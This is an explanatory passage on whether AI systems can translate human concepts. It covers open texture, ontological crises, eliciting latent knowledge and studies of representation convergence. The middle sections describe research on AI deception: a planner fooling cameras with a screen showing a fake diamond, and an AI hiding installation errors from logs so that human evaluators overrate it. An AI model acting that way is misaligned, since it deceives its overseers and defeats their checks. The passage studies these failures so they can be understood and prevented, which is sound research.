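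In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao argues that a description of what causes certain effects can stay exactly true through a change of theory if it includes the experimental conditions. The description "whatever makes this probe read over 1,000 °C on contact" would give a definite answer for the sign. But the potter would have to choose that description over one about the glow, and no past case gives a reason to.

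### The order in which people meet new cases

The philosopher Mark Wilson argued in 1982 that what a concept applies to can depend on which new cases people happen to meet first. He imagined an island tribe that has a word for birds but has never seen an aeroplane. If the islanders first see a plane falling out of the sky, they call it a great silver bird. If they first find the same plane lying in the forest with its crew living inside, they call it a great silver house. Either way, they would feel that they were using their words as they always had. It is therefore hard to argue that "bird" already included or excluded planes before the crash.

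Friedrich Waismann had earlier introduced the term "open texture" for a related feature of language. Roberts and Shapiro, in *Open texture and its ramifications for logic and semantics*, define it as the possibility of an object for which neither the established conventions of meaning nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether a word applies. Waismann's example was an animal that seems to be a cat but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It could be called a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. According to *Open Texture and Analyticity*, the point is that nobody has yet determined how the word "cat" applies in such a case.

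Roberts and Shapiro distinguish open texture from vagueness, and the difference matters for translation. A temperature close to the boundary between two bands was a problem of precision, which better instruments could reduce. With Waismann's cat, better instruments give the AI more facts about the animal but don't help, because the human's concept has no rule that uses those facts.

Chemists faced a choice of this type when they discovered isotopes in the early twentieth century. Atomic weight and chemical behaviour had seemed to go together, but lead from uranium ores turned out to be lighter than ordinary lead while behaving the same way in reactions. Chemists could have treated the two as different elements, but they decided that the charge of the nucleus mattered and kept one name. This was sensible given what they wanted to explain, but an AI could not have derived it from only their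 earlier data and concept of an element.

Wilson's example also suggests that how an AI presents new cases to people can influence their answers. If it shows the potter a photograph of a neon sign, the potter sees only the glow. If the potter touches the unlit tube in the dark before seeing it lit, the probe's answer will seem more natural. Whoever chooses the order can therefore affect the concept the AI is supposed to learn. One precaution would be to show the same cases to different people in different orders and treat the concept as settled only where their answers agree.

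### Carrying a goal into a new model

An AI may also have to extend its own concepts to a new model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of one model, which the agent then replaces with a better one. For example, the goal may be to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature is defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, the goal may no longer mean anything.

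De Blanc proposes a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map can assign each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states under that distribution. To find φ, the method also uses a map in the other direction and adjusts both maps so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible.

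For each action, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate that prediction back. This should match the new model's direct prediction. The old and new models should also make similar predictions about the agent's sensors after translation. De Blanc measures each mismatch by KL divergence, in both directions, and looks for the pair of translation maps with the smallest total divergence.

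He tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between them. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches from random starting points mapped each end to the corresponding end, and mapped the new middle position to the old second and third positions with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end.

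The ends of the corridor are easy because the agent can see them. The published map implies that if the goal had been to stand in the old second position, the new second position would have a value of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. This resembles Field's partial reference, but with weights. The weights come from how the positions fit into the corridor and the agent's sensors, so they don't reflect why anyone wanted the agent to stand there.

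De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It applies only to models with finitely many states, and he left continuous models and agents with changing sensors or motors for later work. The restriction to unchanging sensors is serious for a human and an AI, since the maps have to match predictions about the same sensors.

He also considered defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, because the set of possible perceptions doesn't change when the model does. He rejected this because people care about the world outside the agent. Its perceptions are only a proxy for that world, and the agent might try to manipulate them.

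### Two cameras and a missing diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, presents this worry as a now well-known open problem. It describes an AI trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, and another program that searches for actions whose predicted sensor readings people like. In the main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault.

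Suppose two cameras watch the diamond, and someone replaces it with a screen that shows each camera a picture of it. The latent that is redundant across the cameras is "the cameras show a diamond". In all the owner's past experience, this was true exactly when the diamond was there, so the owner had no reason to distinguish "the cameras show a diamond" from "the diamond is there". They differ whenever something other than the diamond can make both cameras show one. A fault in one camera would make the cameras disagree, but the screen affects both, like the shared calibration file in the earlier thermometer example.

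The search for good plans makes this more serious than an ordinary sensor fault. Suppose guarding the diamond honestly gives a 99% chance that the cameras will still show it tomorrow, because a burglar might succeed, and putting up the screen gives a 99.9% chance. A planner that maximises the chance of the right picture will choose the screen, even if no camera has ever shown a false picture. We therefore can't use the cameras' past error rate to predict their error rate under plans chosen for how they look on camera.

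Adding sensors helps up to a point. The owner could add a scale under the diamond and an instrument that measures how it bends light. The redundant latent would then require all the instruments to indicate a diamond, which excludes the simple screen. If a thief has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each sensor, the chance of deceiving two is 1%, and the chance of deceiving six is one in a million. But if all six send their readings through one computer, and the thief has a 0.1% chance of altering it, the chance of a complete deception can't fall below 0.1%, however many sensors the owner adds. "Every sensor indicates a diamond" means the same as "the diamond is there" only if there is no possible situation in which every sensor indicates a diamond and the diamond is gone.

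The AI's own model may well distinguish "the cameras show a diamond" from "the diamond is there". Knowing that there is a screen helps predict tomorrow's pictures, because the screen could fall over. Both claims could then be functions of the AI's latents. Choosing different parts of the data would separate them. If the parts were the left and right halves of the stone, either half would be enough to identify a diamond, and the screen would not affect the result. But the owner sees only the cameras, and would need the AI's model to locate the halves of the stone in its data.

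Training doesn't automatically solve this. Christiano and colleagues consider a second model, a reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The reporter could translate what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Either method would give the right answers wherever people can check. The answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, and people can't label those cases correctly without another way to find out what happened.

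De Blanc's method fails here too. Suppose the old model has two states, diamond present and diamond absent, and the new model adds a third, in which the diamond is absent but the cameras show it. If nothing changes over time, the best map sends the third state to "diamond present", because that is the old state that predicts the right pictures. The translated goal then values a convincing fake as highly as the diamond. (This is an elementary calculation, not in his paper.)

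### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about what an AI can learn from people's judgments in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of behaviours and the system learns a scoring function from their choices. Earlier analyses assumed that people see everything relevant. Under that assumption, unlimited comparisons determine the score of every sequence of events up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best.

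In the new model, the AI sees the full state of the world and the evaluator sees only observations. For each sequence of observations o, the evaluator has a belief B(s | o), the probability that the actual sequence of events was s. If G(s) is the true score, the evaluator estimates its average under this belief:

estimate(o) = the sum over all s of B(s | o) · G(s)

The evaluator then prefers o to o′ with probability

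1 / (1 + exp(−β · [estimate(o) − estimate(o′)]))

where β is a positive number that is larger for more consistent evaluators. This is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't true of real people, but regard it as optimistic, so they expect practical problems to be at least as bad.

A system that ignores the difference between observations and events learns how good its behaviour looks. Lang and colleagues compare a behaviour that looks best but is not optimal with an optimal behaviour that does not look best. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, the first behaviour shows at least one of two errors. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI looks better because it makes people overestimate its performance more than they would if it behaved optimally. In *overjustification*, people underestimate the AI's performance less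 than they would if it behaved optimally, but it performs worse.

In their example of deceptive inflation, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log. If the evaluator considers hidden errors unlikely enough, the AI learns to hide them. In their example of overjustification, the evaluator dislikes long logs but is overly sceptical that an installation succeeded, so the AI produces long logs as evidence. In their experiments on hiding errors, the AI's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted.

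Suppose the designers know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and allow for them. Unlimited feedback then determines the true score except for a constant and a change from the set that Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. This set contains every change to the scores that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible observation and that could come from assigning rewards to individual states and adding them up over time.

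The diamond is a simple example, though it isn't from their paper. Suppose there is only one time step, and an evaluator who sees a diamond on both cameras assigns 99% probability to its being real and 1% to its being fake. The true scores are 1 for a real diamond and 0 for a fake or an empty vault, so the evaluator's estimate is 0.99. Scores of 0.9 for a real diamond and 9.9 for a fake give the same estimate, since 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.99. The evaluator would make the same choices under either set of scores, but an AI that learned the second set would prefer to fake the diamond.

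If the evaluator has never thought of a fake and gives it no probability, the fake's score doesn't affect the estimate. Feedback is then consistent with any score for a fake, from −1,000 to 1,000. As in the potter's problem, which involved categories rather than values, the human's past judgments don't determine the new case, so the learning system has to make its own assumption about it.

The ambiguity isn't always harmful, and sometimes there is none. In the example with long logs, the evaluator's choices and known beliefs fully determine the true scores. Some changes to the scores would leave the evaluator's choices the same, but they don't correspond to any rewards for individual states, so the assumed structure of the scores rules them out. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI suppressed messages. The feedback therefore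 determines only an average of the scores for those two cases, and some scores that fit the feedback would reward hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method in four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were available to the system. The corrected method found the best action in three of them, and the uncorrected method found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because according to the theory the feedback should have left an ambiguity. They also proved that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the scores.

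For realistic tasks, it would be very difficult to write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, and these beliefs can differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the features they care about instead, which assumes that someone can find those features in the AI's description of the world. Another suggestion is to combine easy judgments from partial observations with some more laborious ones from full observations. In the vault, that could mean opening the door now and then. A few inspections of ordinary nights would probably not include a fake, so the owner would also have to stage some, and could stage only the kinds that somebody had already thought of.

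## What do experiments on systems with different inputs or different predictions show?

Most of the evidence so far has come from derivations and small simulations. Researchers have also compared the representations of large trained systems, some of which received entirely different types of data. Representations are the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, such as a photograph, before producing its output.

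None of these studies tests the theorem directly, because none measured mediation or redundancy errors. They mostly measure how similar two systems' representations are, which is indirect evidence about agents that observe different data or hold different probabilities. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its authors also discouraged a simple reading of such results, writing that anyone trying to apply the work directly to language models was probably "very deeply confused" about the theory, about language and about intelligence.

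### Photographs and captions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event, so a model trained only on images and a model trained only on text should come to represent the event in similar ways.

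To test this, they gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each photograph, they found the other photographs that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption, using the language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap tended to be greater for language models that were better at predicting text.

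The overlap was small in absolute terms. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one vision model and one language model on 1,024 photographs and their captions. This means that, on average, 1.35 of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption, compared with about 0.1 matches by chance.

In an idealised version of the hypothesis, every observation is a one-to-one function of the underlying event, so neither the photograph nor the caption loses any information. Someone could then compute either from the other, and the two models would in effect have the same observables under different labels. This version therefore excludes the difference in data that matters for the theorem. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors do lose some information, which may limit how far representations can converge. Touch, for example,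 can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

### Larger collections and better controls

Part of the apparent convergence came from the methods of comparison. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated networks can look similar by chance if their representations have many dimensions and the test has few examples. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score well. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can be higher even if they are no more alike than smaller models.

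As a control, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the examples so that photographs and captions no longer belonged together, and redid the comparison each time. They counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this reduced the correlation between similarity and the language model's skill from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the representations' overall geometry, but the correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks are converging on which examples are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

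Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, which Koepke and colleagues consider a coarse test. If a collection has only a few photographs of cars, they will be the nearest neighbours of any car in both models. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it may be a caption that names the same model of car.

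They therefore kept the original 1,024 examples but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million images and captions, the score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for the single nearest fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models fell much less in the same test, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the drop. The overlap between vision and language remained stable when the test used the nearest 1% of examples instead of the nearest ten. Both types of model group cars with other cars, for example, but they differ in which cars they place closest together.

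The claim that better language models are more similar to vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 examples. The trend partly continued when they measured skill by tests close to next-word prediction, but similarity levelled off among recent models when they used tests of reasoning and knowledge.

One explanation for the remaining gap is that captions leave things out. To test this, Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write longer captions for another set of photographs. Agreement between vision and language models rose until the captions were about 100 to 250 words long, then stopped rising. When agreement was measured by whether two models rank all pairs of photographs in the same order of similarity, it stayed at 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Since models of the same type agreed closely on fine details,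 the researchers concluded that vision and language models organise those details differently.

### Similar representations and translatable ones

The fall to 0.008 doesn't show that translation fails, because the theorem is only about whether one agent's latents determine the other's concept, not whether the two are organised alike. The scrambled temperature in an earlier example would score badly on a similarity test because scrambling moves neighbouring values apart, but someone with the right table could still recover the temperature exactly.

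High similarity doesn't show that translation works, either. Two models could identify cars in exactly the same photographs while only one of them records whether the headlights are on. That difference would barely lower the similarity score, but a person looking for "headlights on" in the other model wouldn't find it.

Building a translator is closer to what the theorem describes. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map. The combined system described images and answered questions about them well, so the map must have carried over a lot of useful information. But that performance doesn't measure how many bits about a particular concept the translation lost.

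A successful translation between two models doesn't show what their shared concept refers to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish a shared representation of reality, because the structure may reflect a spurious correlation. In the earlier vault example, two models trained on the cameras' pictures could agree perfectly without either having a concept of the diamond being there.

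### Molecules as text and as coordinates

The inputs to scientific models differ in a more controlled way, because the same molecule can be written as text listing its atoms and bonds or as three-dimensional coordinates. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, with a random model as a baseline. The researchers sampled 50,000 structures from each dataset and measured the overlap of the 25 nearest neighbours and the similarity of the overall geometry.

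For small organic molecules, some text-based and coordinate-based models were more alike than any of the vision and language models in the earlier work. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this to the choice of molecules, nearly all of which were close to their lowest-energy shape, so the list of atoms and bonds contained most of the information in the coordinates. The models came close to having shared observables, even though their inputs looked very different. A molecule that bends into many shapes would be a harder test, because its text is the same for every shape.

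One of their measures is directional, like the theorem. It takes examples that are nearest neighbours in one representation and checks how close they are in the other. If closeness in the first implies closeness in the second, but not the reverse, the first contains the second's information and more. An AI that tracked both the temperature and a microscopic tag would compare this way with a human who tracked only the temperature. The measure still depends on distances, so it could miss a concept stored in scrambled form.

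On materials like those in their training data, the accurate models had similar representations, while the weak models' representations differed from each other. Models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture. On large molecules that most of the models had never encountered, nearly all of them predicted badly, yet their representations contained almost the same information and missed the same details. A human and an AI could likewise appear to share a concept in a new situation because neither distinguishes the cases that matter.

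In one case in the study, finer data didn't help. General-purpose language models resembled the specialised text-based models when they read a molecule as text. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave one of them atomic coordinates instead, its representations were close to noise, even though the coordinates contain more information. The earlier result for finer data assumes that the AI's latents explain the data it receives, which isn't true of a system that can't use that data.

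### The same inputs, with better predictions

Other comparisons keep the inputs the same and vary how well the systems predict. Huh and colleagues gave the same photographs to 78 vision models and found that the most capable models had similar representations, while weaker ones varied more. Edamadaka and colleagues found that the better models of materials predicted energy, the more their representations resembled those of the best model. Both results fit the idea that agents with similar predictions tend to have similar latents, but the models also differed in training data and size, which could explain part of the trend. However, one family of models predicted the energies of small molecules well but had representations unlike those of the other accurate models.

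The most relevant study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), involves people and AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. The human and the machine both see the whole board, so they disagree only about which moves will turn out well.

They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation, and first checked whether they could find concepts that people already had. On positions held back for testing, the directions for a set of strategic themes met their defining conditions 92% of the time. The figure was 76% for concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program, and 99% for concepts about individual pieces, which are an easier test because the pieces are part of the input. The theorem covers translation in this direction,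 and it worked fairly well for these concepts despite AlphaZero's much better predictions.

They then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They kept directions that carried information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles:

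| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles per stage. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated, because the pawn's advance weakened Black's defences. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square it retreated to, and understood the purpose of the extra move after reading AlphaZero's analysis. On four new puzzles about the same concept, this player found AlphaZero's plan in two, after finding it in none of the first four.

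These gains are encouraging, but they are limited evidence of how well such concepts transfer in general. Schut and colleagues compared each player's score with the same player's earlier score, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and some players mentioned that move in their comments but chose another. They had also selected the concepts for being teachable, so the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are too difficult for people to learn.

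Disagreement in chess is also unusual because anyone with unlimited time could work out the best move from the board and the rules. The players and AlphaZero differ in how well they calculate or judge positions, whereas the theorem's agents have no limits on calculation. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents like Alice and Bob, who would disagree about the million-bit channel however long they thought about it.

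### Does the agreement come from human data?

The photographs and captions in these experiments came from people, who chose what to record and used cameras and other instruments suited to human scale. Critics argue that the models may resemble each other because of this common origin, and not because the world would lead any observer to the same concepts.

Some evidence supports this objection. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement about categories. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models of every type converge towards the structure of language, which people created. The scientific models also depended heavily on which dataset their developers used.

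*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) emphasises that vision models and language models can be alike even when their training data don't overlap. The data still have a common origin, though, because people photograph dogs and write about dogs for many of the same reasons.

AlphaZero is a better reply because it learned without human games, and Schut and colleagues still found human strategic themes in its representations. Something about chess itself must have led both people and AlphaZero to those themes, so agents can share concepts without sharing human-made training data. The reply is limited because people invented the rules, and because AlphaZero and its opponents see the same pieces on the same squares, which leaves open whether agents can share concepts without shared observables.

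The objection also matters less when someone wants to find the concept of a car in a model trained on human photographs, because they can use the agreement whatever its cause. It becomes a serious problem when an AI collects its own data with unfamiliar instruments, which none of these studies tested.

### Measuring translation as the overlap shrinks

The obvious missing experiment would vary how many observables two systems share and measure what is lost in translation. Koepke and colleagues cite related work in which the similarity of representations depended on the balance between shared and unique information. A more direct test would use a simulated system whose hidden variables are known, so that researchers could measure the loss in bits. (The design below and its numbers are elementary consequences of the theorem, not published results.)

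Suppose a simulated vessel of gas has a valve that is open half the time. One learner stands in for the human and has ten instruments in each of two chunks of the gas. Each instrument shows whether the valve is open and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A second learner stands in for the AI and starts with the same instruments, but the experimenters gradually replace them with instruments that respond to other things, such as humidity. At each stage, they train the second learner to predict one chunk's readings from the other's, and treat its internal representation as its latent.

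That latent comes from a single chunk, so it can't leave less uncertainty about the valve than the chunk itself does. If it also mediates exactly between the chunks, the theorem says how much uncertainty it can leave at most:

| Shared instruments in each chunk | Least possible loss | Greatest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 5 | 0.04 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 2 | 0.26 bits | 0.52 bits |
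| 1 | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The experimenters could measure the actual loss by training a separate program to predict the valve's position from the second learner's latent, then scoring its probabilities on new occasions. The average score in bits is an upper estimate of the remaining uncertainty. As a control, they could shuffle the occasions, which should bring the loss back to about 1 bit. If the loss stayed above the highest value in the table, either the latent doesn't mediate or the program can't decode it. Measuring the mediation error would help distinguish the two, and is feasible in a system this simple.

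A second version of the experiment would replace the shared instruments with different ones that also respond to the valve. The greatest possible loss would stay at 0.005 bits even when the learners had no instruments in common, as in the earlier example with thermometers and pressure gauges. If the measured loss rose only in the first version, the cause would be the missing information about the valve, not the lack of shared instruments. A third version could keep all the instruments the same but train the second learner in a vessel whose valve is almost always open, to test separately how much disagreement about probabilities the translation can tolerate.
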